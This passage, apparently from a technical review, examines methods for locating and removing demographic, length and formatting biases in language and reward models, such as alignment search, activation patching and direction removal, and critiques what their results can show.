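The same problem would arise with responses in African American Language and White Mainstream English. Features that separate the two could represent the writer's race, or just grammar and spelling. If a classifier that counts grammatical forms separates the texts equally well, the separation alone is no evidence that the features represent race. Even if that classifier did worse, this would not prove that they represent race, because the texts might differ in something it does not count.

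### Searching for a race subspace

Distributed alignment search starts from a change in behaviour instead of a collection of texts. The researcher runs the model on a target text and a source text, then replaces only the part of the target's activation that lies in a chosen subspace:

new activation = target's activation outside the subspace + source's activation inside it

At first the subspace is arbitrary. Training adjusts its directions until the swap makes the model behave as the researcher specified.

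*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) applied this method to Gemma 2B Instruct and LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct, which are language models that answered "Yes" or "No", not reward models. Each admissions prompt gave an applicant's name, grades, number of clubs and number of strong recommendation letters, and asked whether one of 20 universities should admit them. Each hiring prompt gave an applicant's name, years of experience, degree and number of referrals, and asked whether they should be hired for one of 40 jobs. The names came from four lists of 100, one each for Asian, Black, Latino and White people.

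Both models were biased. Gemma admitted 26% more White than Black applicants, while LLaMA hired 60% more Asian than White applicants. Instructions not to discriminate often made matters worse. One simple instruction more than doubled Gemma's hiring bias, and several others led it to reject every applicant.

For each training example, Nguyen and Tan paired a target applicant with a source applicant whose qualifications were usually different. They recorded the model's decision when the target's qualifications appeared with the source's name. They then trained the subspace so that swapping its contents, without changing the name in the prompt, led to the same decision.

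Their main measure, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of test pairs in which the swap and the real change of name produce the same decision. They balanced the kinds of decision in the test, so an uninformative swap scores about 50%. Gemma's best accuracy was 85% in admissions and 84% in hiring, both at the prompt's final token in the middle layers. The paper reports LLaMA's best accuracy as 74% in one place and 72% in another. In Gemma's admissions task, the trained subspace also did better than a random one for every university.

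This shows that a swap in the subspace can often have the same effect as changing the name. Nguyen and Tan call it a race subspace, but they never specified race in the training. A source name could also differ from the target name in gender, apparent class or familiarity. If any of these differences affected the decision, the search would have favored a subspace that included it.

The subspaces were also large enough to hold many kinds of information. Gemma's had 500 of 2,048 dimensions, almost a quarter, and LLaMA's had 1,000 of 3,072. Nguyen and Tan chose these sizes because they worked best for reducing bias, and found that smaller subspaces interfered less with other information but needed more training examples.

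### Averaging over races

Nguyen and Tan then replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all four groups. To measure bias, they gave the same qualifications to an applicant of each race and calculated the standard deviation of the four decisions, counting "Yes" as 1 and "No" as 0. They averaged this over profiles and multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means race never changed the decision, and the maximum of 50 means every profile split the groups two against two.

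| | Bias score | Asian applicants accepted | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions | 13.54 → 5.75 | 58.0% → 59.5% | 49.8% → 62.8% | 51.8% → 61.8% | 62.0% → 57.5% |
| Gemma, hiring | 8.55 → 5.31 | 63.8% → 66.0% | 62.0% → 67.5% | 62.3% → 67.3% | 69.5% → 66.0% |
| LLaMA, admissions | 14.20 → 9.58 | 56.0% → 50.0% | 51.3% → 52.8% | 51.5% → 54.8% | 50.5% → 56.0% |
| LLaMA, hiring | 26.79 → 37.84 | 83.0% → 19.8% | 65.8% → 68.8% | 78.8% → 54.5% | 50.0% → 84.5% |

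Averaging reduced Gemma's bias by 57% in admissions and 37% in hiring, with little change in its overall acceptance rate. It reduced LLaMA's bias in admissions by about a third but increased its bias in hiring.

In all four rows, the group with the highest acceptance rate before averaging had the lowest, or tied for it, afterward. The new differences are small for Gemma and could partly be chance, but they are very large for LLaMA's hiring decisions. After averaging, every applicant has the same values in the subspace, so the remaining differences must come from information about the name elsewhere in the network. That information now lowers the acceptance rate of the group that the model originally accepted most often. Perhaps it had always partly offset the effect of the subspace, or perhaps the averaged values created an unnatural combination that later layers processed strangely.

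Deleting the contents of the subspace was less reliable. It reduced Gemma's bias in admissions to 2.60 but made the model reject every applicant in hiring. Deleting a random subspace of the same size made it reject every applicant in both tasks, so the failure in hiring was not specific to the race subspace.

### Does the subspace transfer?

A representation of race should be useful in more than one kind of prompt. In three new settings, Nguyen and Tan tried averaging over the subspace they had found for Gemma in admissions.

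In hiring, deleting the subspace lowered the bias score from 7.28 to 2.67. But deleting a random subspace also lowered it, to 3.95, so only part of the improvement is evidence for a shared representation. On the same admissions prompt rewritten as a bulleted list, the score fell from 9.50 to 3.11, but only because Gemma rejected nearly everyone; its acceptance rate dropped by 37 percentage points. A subspace trained on the bulleted list worked fairly well on ordinary sentences, and nobody has explained why.

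The third setting replaced names with explicit statements of race. The bias score fell from 22.32 to 4.83, but averaging the model's entire activation at that position lowered it about as much, to 5.05.

Gemma accepted 62% of applicants with White names, the highest rate of any group, but only 19% of applicants described as White, the lowest rate of any group. Because the two cues had opposite effects, it is less surprising that a subspace trained to imitate the effect of names failed to transfer to explicit statements.

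Transfer was weaker still in LLaMA. By contrast, Karvonen and Marks's directions worked across quite different prompts. But the two teams used different models, and Karvonen and Marks intervened at every layer, whereas Nguyen and Tan changed one layer at one token. The comparison therefore does not show whether Karvonen and Marks's averages captured a more general representation of race or whether intervening at every layer left the name fewer ways to affect the output.

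### A control that separates race from class

Changing the training target would help to determine what a subspace contains. Suppose a reward model gives the same response these scores when only the author's name changes:

| | Name suggests a higher class | Name suggests a lower class |
|---|---|---|
| Name suggests a White author | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Name suggests a Black author | 4.3 | 4.0 |

Ordinary lists of names mostly compare the 4.5 with the 4.0. A search that has to reproduce this change does best if its subspace includes both race and class. A better experiment would separate them as follows:

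1. Ask people, and the language model underlying the reward model, to rate names for race and class. Select names for all four cells, with similar familiarity and the same gender.
2. Train the subspace only on pairs that differ in race and match in class.
3. Using new names, run the text with a White, higher-class name and copy in the subspace's contents from the text with a Black, lower-class name.
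4. Compare the result with the four real scores.

If the subspace carries only race, the score should be 4.3, as it is for a Black, higher-class name. If it carries only class, the score should be 4.2, and if it carries both, 4.0. A score of 4.5 would mean the swap had no effect. Since these values are close together, the researcher would need many pairs of names. The researcher would also run a second search, trained on pairs that differ only in class, to check that the method can find class at all.

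Names are imperfect for this purpose because the higher-class Black names may also carry a weaker racial signal, as Gaddis's results suggest. A second test is to state the author's education or occupation in the text. A third is to copy the subspace's contents from a self-description, such as "I am black.", into a text with a name.

### Effects that the network does not normally produce

A trained subspace can also reproduce the expected change in output even if the model does not normally use that subspace to produce it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this illusion, which arises when a subspace combines two directions. The first correlates with the attribute but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but does not normally vary with the attribute.

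Suppose a White name raises a score from 4 to 5 through some other part of the network. At the site under study, the activation has two numbers, p and q. The first is 1 for White names and −1 for Black names, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for every ordinary text, but later layers would add it to the score if it changed. A researcher patches this site in the text with the Black name:

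| What the researcher copies from the White-name text | p | q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| The whole activation | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Only the part along the direction (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Only the part along the direction (1, −1) | 0 | −1 | 3 |

Copying the activation along the direction (1, 1) exactly reproduces the effect of changing the name, even though the name's real effect does not pass through this site. Copying the whole activation has no effect, which shows that the first result is an illusion. Using a larger subspace does not prevent the illusion, because it persists if the added directions are ones along which the activations hardly vary.

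Zhengxuan Wu and others dispute this interpretation in a 2024 reply. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) summarises one of their arguments, that an explanation found by alignment search is still useful if it predicts and controls the model's behaviour. This defence is reasonable if the goal is only to control a reward model. But an auditor who reports that the model uses race is making a claim about its normal operation, and that claim is false if the pathway the search found is dormant.

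Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a more general way to detect exaggerated effects. They prove that the effects of patching an activation's orthogonal parts add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole activation. In the table, the two parts' effects of +1 and −1 sum to the whole activation's effect of 0. A part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts move the output in the opposite direction.

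Tanyel and Ayvaz found that trained directions often move a model's answer further than replacing the entire input does, largely because of the training objective. In one small language model, a single trained direction just before the output moved the answer about three times as far. The usual objective, cross-entropy, keeps rewarding larger shifts towards the desired answer. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared.

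Nguyen and Tan used cross-entropy, and their accuracy measure counts only yes-or-no decisions, so it could not reveal an overshoot. Their averaging results contain a possible sign of an illusion. In Gemma's admissions task, the White acceptance rate was originally 12 points above the Black rate. Averaging the whole activation at the final token left the White rate 13 points higher, but averaging only the subspace left it 5 points lower. Averaging the subspace therefore had a much larger effect than averaging the whole activation. This does not prove an illusion, because averaging the whole activation also removes the applicant's qualifications from that position, and effects on yes-or-no decisions need not be additive.

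A better test is easier with reward models because their output is a number. A researcher could take pairs of prompts that differ only in the name and train the subspace to reproduce the exact change in the score gap between two responses. Patching the whole site in the same pairs would then show how much of the change normally passes through that site.

### Several explanations of one network

Even without dormant pathways, more than one explanation can pass every test. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every candidate circuit, meaning every subset of the network that might compute the function.

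They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. They also worked in the other direction, taking two different algorithms for the task and looking for parts of the network that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms fitted, in 159 ways in total, all with perfect interchange accuracy. Larger networks generally had more explanations, while training on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks.

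These networks are far simpler than a reward model. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might be less severe in large models, but argue that someone would have to show this. If the problem is no less severe in reward models, two teams could find different race subspaces in the same model, both with high accuracy, and have no agreed way to choose between them.

The choice of method can make the problem worse. Alignment search normally uses linear maps, such as rotations of the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm for the task it performs. They also tried flexible non-linear maps on untrained networks with random weights. Interchange accuracy exceeded 80% on a task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, and reached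 100% on completing a sentence with the name that appears only once. The untrained networks could not do the second task, so the map itself had evidently learned to produce the right answers.

### How far restrictions and controls help

Nguyen and Tan used linear subspaces, so this last result does not apply to them directly. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy on the name task only after the language model was fully trained, and their accuracy improved roughly in step with the model's. This suggests that a linear search depends more on what the network has learned. But linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the network they were supposed to explain, so they can learn part of the task too. A linear search also assumes that the network stores race linearly, which it cannot test.

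Testing on names that were not used in training can also reveal memorisation. When Sutter and colleagues did this, their flexible map failed, which means that it had learned facts about particular names. Nguyen and Tan do not report reserving any of their 400 names for the test, so part of their 85% could come from memorised names. New names would not solve the labelling problem, because if Black names suggest a lower class in both the training and test lists, a subspace that encodes class will still pass.

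A control attribute can test whether the search succeeds only because the subspace is large. A researcher could divide the names into two arbitrary groups and train the same kind of search to make the model answer "Yes" for one group and "No" for the other. If a 500-dimensional subspace did this about as well as it imitated real changes of name, its success with race would be weak evidence about how the network represents race. The random subspaces that Nguyen and Tan used for comparison do not test this, because they were not trained. Running the search on a copy of the model with random weights would be another useful control.

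A subspace that passed all these tests, including the control for class, would be a much better candidate for a representation of race than any found so far, though other subspaces might pass too. Two subspaces could give the same results for every name but different results for dialect or self-descriptions, and testing those cues could eliminate one of them. If they gave the same results for every cue, an auditor could reasonably conclude that the model uses information about race but would not know which subspace it normally uses.

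## Suppressing a suspected mediator as a test

An auditor who suspects that an activation M carries a score gap can hold M at the same value for every text and check whether the gap disappears. Researchers have tried versions of this on reward models, mostly to reduce a preference for long or heavily formatted responses. As a test of a mechanism, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. If the whole gap runs through M, and nothing else takes over when M is fixed, then fixing M closes the gap.
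2. If M carries only the attribute, then fixing M leaves the model's unrelated judgements alone.
3. A researcher fixes M. The gap closes, and the unrelated judgements stay the same.
4. Therefore the gap ran through M, and M carried only the attribute.

If suppressing a suspected mediator closes the score gap, that doesn't prove the mediator carried the gap, because other explanations predict the same result. A gap that persists is easier to interpret. Either part of it comes through another pathway, or another part of the model took over the mediator's role.

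| Score gap | Unrelated judgements | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Closes | Unchanged | M carries the attribute, or something that accompanies it in the test texts |
| Closes | Worse | M also carried something the model needs, or the intervention damaged the network |
| Persists | Unchanged | The model doesn't use M, a proxy or a backup route carries the gap, or the intervention was too weak |
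| Persists | Worse | M matters for other judgements |
| Widens or reverses | Either | M was offsetting another path, or its fixed value was unnatural |

Suppose a name lowers a score by 0.5, of which 0.3 passes through a race activation and 0.2 through a class activation. Holding the race activation fixed reduces the gap to 0.2. This reduction is evidence that the model uses race, even though a gap remains, and the remaining gap is the effect of class.

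The second premise covers only unrelated judgements. If M represents the user's sex, holding it fixed should make the model worse at the earlier haemoglobin question, where the correct diagnosis depends on sex. An intervention that closes a gender gap but does not worsen such answers has probably not removed all of the model's representation of sex.

### Fixing neurons that track length

Shinoda and colleagues used 500 examples from RewardBench to find neurons whose activations at the last token correlated with a stylistic feature. The features were length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt's wording, exclamation marks and bold text. Their method, CIRM, fixes the most strongly correlated neurons at their median values and treats the remaining difference between two responses' scores as a controlled direct effect.

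The table shows results for FsfairX, a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The length penalty subtracts 0.001 from the score for each character.

| | Accuracy when the better response is shorter | Accuracy when the better response is longer | How often FsfairX preferred the longer response in new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.93% | 95.14% | 63.19% |
| CIRM | 78.02% | 95.25% | 63.35% |
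| Length penalty | 85.12% | 93.45% | 41.11% |

The published percentages in the first column fit a total of 1,210 comparisons. If that is the total, CIRM corrected one comparison on net, and the length penalty corrected 87.

If the controlled direct effect is almost as large as the total effect, then fixing these neurons removed almost none of FsfairX's preference for length. There are several possible reasons:

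- The neurons track length, but the score hardly depends on them. Choosing neurons by correlation cannot rule this out.
- There were too few of them. CIRM fixed about 1,900 neurons in FsfairX, or 0.085% of the total, compared with 21,500 (1.7%) in a smaller model called GRM. In GRM, the share of longer responses preferred did fall, from 54.85% to 51.71%. Shinoda and colleagues favour this explanation.
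- Other routes carry the same information. Most of the correlated neurons were in early layers, and later attention layers can gather information about length again from other positions.

To test the first explanation, a researcher could copy the chosen neurons' activations from a long response into a short one. If the score didn't change, the model would not be relying on those neurons alone, although a backup could still hide their effect. To test the second, the researcher could fix the activations of more and more neurons in FsfairX.

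Shinoda and colleagues also used FsfairX to label preference data for training a version of Llama 3. With CIRM, the trained model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 37.78% to 39.49%. FsfairX preferred longer responses as often as before, so this improvement is not evidence that CIRM removed the length bias.

### Removing features of formatting

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated 500 pairs of responses with the same wording, one with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text and one without. To choose what to suppress, they looked for sparse autoencoder features that were consistently more active in the formatted versions. They then set the top ten to zero.

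They tested six reward models on RM-Bench, which pairs correct answers with incorrect ones. The correct answer has better formatting than the incorrect one in the easy split, the same formatting in the normal split, and worse formatting in the hard split. The figures below are averages over the six models.

| | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| Ten features set to zero | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |
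| Average difference subtracted | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% |

Zeroing the features raised accuracy on the hard split by 7.3 points and lowered it on the easy split by 5.1. Weakening a preference for formatting should have this effect, since a model that ignored formatting should do about equally well on all three splits. But the accuracy gap between the easy and hard splits fell only from 41.9 points to 29.5, so about 70% of it remained. Other features may account for the rest, or the answers may differ in other aspects of style.

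The last row shows a bias score improving for the wrong reason. Sun and colleagues subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain activations from every text's activations. This raised accuracy on the hard split more than SteerRM did, but accuracy on the normal split fell to near chance, so anyone who looked only at the hard split would have chosen the worse method.

Sun and colleagues' comparison does not establish their conclusion that raw activations mix formatting with quality and that a sparse autoencoder is therefore necessary. Subtracting the same vector from two texts' activations at a layer leaves the difference between them unchanged at that layer, but it shifts both, perhaps into a range that later layers cannot process normally. A fairer comparison would hold the activations' component along that vector's direction constant.

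Passing the activations through the autoencoder changed scores by 0.65 to 1.14 in the layers used, even when no features were removed. A researcher should therefore compare the edited model both with the original and with a model whose activations pass through the autoencoder with every feature kept.

A feature that is safe to remove from one reward model may be important in another. When Sun and colleagues took the features they had found in a Skywork model and removed them from a model called Tulu, accuracy on the hard split rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but accuracy on the normal split, where formatting gives no advantage, fell from 73.8% to 63.4%.

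### Removing a direction just before the score

*One Bias After Another* removes a single direction from the final activation. Let d be the average activation for texts with a feature minus the average for texts without it, and let p be d rescaled to length 1. The edited activation is

h′ = h − (p·h)p

The study tested this on five reward models, including the Skywork-Reward-V2 model with 8 billion parameters that Demir and colleagues used. These are some of the results for that model:

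| Bias | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Accuracy when the correct answer is wordy | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Uncertainty | Accuracy lost when the correct answer sounds unsure | 23.1 points | 1.8 points |
| Position | Variation in accuracy with the correct option's position, on maths questions | 7.8 points | 6.4 points |
| Sycophancy | Switching from a right answer to the user's wrong one, on BigBench | 36.5% | 16.0% |
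| Sycophancy | Switching from a wrong answer to the user's right one, on BigBench | 57.0% | 16.8% |

The intervention worked well for length and uncertainty but only slightly for position. When the correct answer was concise, accuracy hardly changed (84.9% to 84.5%), which suggests that the length direction carried little other important information. For sycophancy, the intervention made the model less likely to adopt a user's mistakes but also much less likely to accept a user's corrections.

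The study also counts a preference for the writing styles of particular language models as resistant to this kind of correction, though the evidence for that is weaker. A linear classifier could partly detect style in the activations, but removing one direction reduced a new classifier's performance almost to chance in four of the five reward models. The same thing happened with uncertainty, which the study counts as easy to correct.

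For a reward model with a linear readout, simple algebra shows how little a closed gap can prove here. The average score gap between the two sets of texts is w·d. After the edit, it is

w·(d − (p·d)p) = w·(d − d) = 0

The edit therefore reduces the average gap to exactly zero in the texts used to find the direction, whatever caused the gap. If d came from names that suggest both race and class, the edit would close the gap in both the race model and the class model described earlier. Only results on other texts and other judgements are informative.

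A gap can also shrink because all the scores move closer together. In one Skywork model, removing the uncertainty direction reduced the average difference between the scores of preferred and rejected responses on RewardBench 2 from 20.2 points to 5.2, while accuracy hardly changed. A demographic gap in that model might shrink by a similar proportion, even though the direction has nothing to do with demographics. Researchers should therefore compare the gap with the spread of scores. GRPO divides scores by their standard deviation, so shrinking every difference by the same proportion would have almost no effect on training.

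### Training a reward model to ignore an attribute

Another approach is to discourage the reward model, during training, from using an attribute. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty to the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The penalty measures how much a distribution differs between groups of texts, such as those that mention different demographic groups. One version compares the groups across all texts, and a "conditional" version compares them separately within preferred and rejected responses.

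Wang and colleagues aim for counterfactual invariance, but their penalty only enforces that the distribution is the same for every group. They acknowledge that this condition is necessary for invariance but does not guarantee it. Suppose that changing the group raises one response's score from 4 to 5 and lowers another's from 5 to 4. Each group then has one score of 4 and one of 5, yet both scores depend on the group.

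It is also unclear which distribution the penalty equalised. The paper describes a penalty on the model's internal representation, but its final training formula applies the penalty to the score. Equal scores would be even weaker evidence of what the network represents.

For the demographic experiment, Wang and colleagues selected 35,567 examples with demographic terms from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They trained reward models on these examples, used each one to train a language model, and asked the language models to make decisions such as whether a patient should have priority for a kidney transplant. The numbers below measure how strongly each attribute affected the decisions, so lower is better.

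| Reward model used in training | Stated gender | Stated race | Stated age | Implied gender | Implied race | Implied age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.181 | 0.230 | 0.261 |
| With penalty | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.070 | 0.213 | 0.036 |
| With conditional penalty | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.264 | 0.181 | 0.060 |

The average over all six columns fell from 0.121 to 0.058 with the ordinary penalty and to 0.084 with the conditional penalty. The changes differed greatly between attributes. With the ordinary penalty, age accounted for almost two thirds of the improvement for implied attributes, and race for only about 5%. The conditional penalty made the effect of implied gender worse, and both penalties increased the small effect of stated age.

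These results describe the language models' decisions after reinforcement learning, not the reward models' scores. They suggest that the penalty can make a chatbot less discriminatory overall, but they do not show whether the reward models stopped using race or gender.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, assume that hidden variables generate the text, some spurious and some relevant to quality. They prove that, under their assumptions, the relevant variables can be identified from the data, and they train reward models on estimates of those variables. An auditor could not use this guarantee to learn how an existing reward model computes its scores.

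### Is demographic bias more like length or more like sycophancy?

*One Bias After Another* gives fairness as an example of a bias that resists linear correction, but does not test this. Whether it does may depend on the cue. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues created artificial sycophancy, in which the preferred response usually began "Yes, you are right." The conditional penalty cut the share of prompts for which all 50 sampled responses contained the phrase from 93% to 20%. A fixed phrase is probably easier to remove than a general tendency to agree, and the effect of "I am a woman." may likewise be easier to remove than the effects of a dialect.

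A reward model can also favor stereotypes for one demographic attribute and anti-stereotypes for another. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 16 reward models on StereoSet and found that 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none preferred gender anti-stereotypes. For race, seven preferred stereotypes and seven preferred anti-stereotypes. Subtracting a fixed amount for "stereotyping" might therefore reduce one bias and worsen another.

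The results of Demir and colleagues suggest that a single reward model might have both kinds of bias, since theirs had a constant preference for the white prompt and a bonus for responses scored under their own prompt. If a researcher removes the average difference between the final activations under the two prompts, the constant preference becomes zero, by the algebra above. But if the network encodes the match between prompt and response in a direction perpendicular to that difference, the whole bonus remains, and only the bonus can affect GRPO.

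The bonus resembles sycophancy in two ways. It depends on how the response relates to the prompt, and the same sensitivity can be useful, since a good answer sometimes should depend on the person. An experiment on the Skywork model that both studies used could test how far the resemblance goes:

1. Score responses written for each group under both prompts, using pairs for which the answer should not change. Set some of the pairs aside for testing.
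2. Compute a "match" direction, which is the average activation when prompt and response match minus the average when they don't. Remove it.
3. Measure the bonus on the pairs set aside, relative to the spread of scores.
4. Measure accuracy on prompts where the attribute should affect the answer, such as the blood-test question.
5. Remove random directions, and match directions for unrelated descriptions such as "left-handed", for comparison.
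6. Repeat with names and dialects.

If the bonus disappears and accuracy on the blood-test prompts holds up, the bias is like length. If accuracy falls along with the bonus, the bias is like sycophancy, and a single linear correction would remove useful information along with the bias. The constant preference seems likely to behave like length and the bonus like sycophancy, but nobody appears to have run the experiment.

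### Why a closed gap does not identify the mechanism

The length penalty is the simplest example of a repair that does not locate a mechanism. It reduced FsfairX's preference for long responses without using any information about the network's internals. A developer could similarly add 0.5 to the score of every response with a name common among Black people. That might close a gap on average, but the developer would learn nothing about its cause.

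Fixing an activation inside the network can be just as misleading. Suppose R is 1 for a name common among white people and 0 for one common among Black people, and P is 1 when the response gives personal advice and 0 otherwise. An invented reward model calculates

r = 4 + 0.5 × R × P

When a response gives personal advice, it scores 4.5 with one name and 4.0 with the other. If most responses don't give personal advice, the median of P is 0, and fixing P at 0 gives both names a score of 4.0. This closes the gap even though P is not a mediator, since changing the name does not change P. Patching reveals the mistake, because P is 1 in both texts and copying it from one to the other has no effect, whereas copying R changes the score by 0.5. Before calling an activation a mediator, a researcher should check that the cue changes it and that patching this change changes the score.

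A repair that succeeds on test data may still fail in training. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with GRPO and penalised long responses. The strongest penalty cut the average length from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence (0.84 instead of 0.80 on a 0-to-1 scale), and its accuracy on trivia questions dropped from 56% to 41%. The penalty had probably discouraged careful hedging as well as length. Similarly, suppressing a race direction could lead a language model to exploit dialect or signs of social class instead.

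Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on a fixed set of test responses can rule this out in general. They construct four cases with the same reward model, the same repair and the same test data, but different starting language models. Every test score is the same in all four, even if the tester knows each response's true quality. After training, however, the repair succeeds in the first case, succeeds but also shifts another bias in the second, shifts another bias without improving quality in the third, and only lowers quality in the fourth.

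Measuring quality and the other biases again after training would distinguish these cases. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs and found none that reported enough of this evidence. These measurements would show whether a repair worked, but not whether the reward model produced the original gap through the activation the researchers suppressed.
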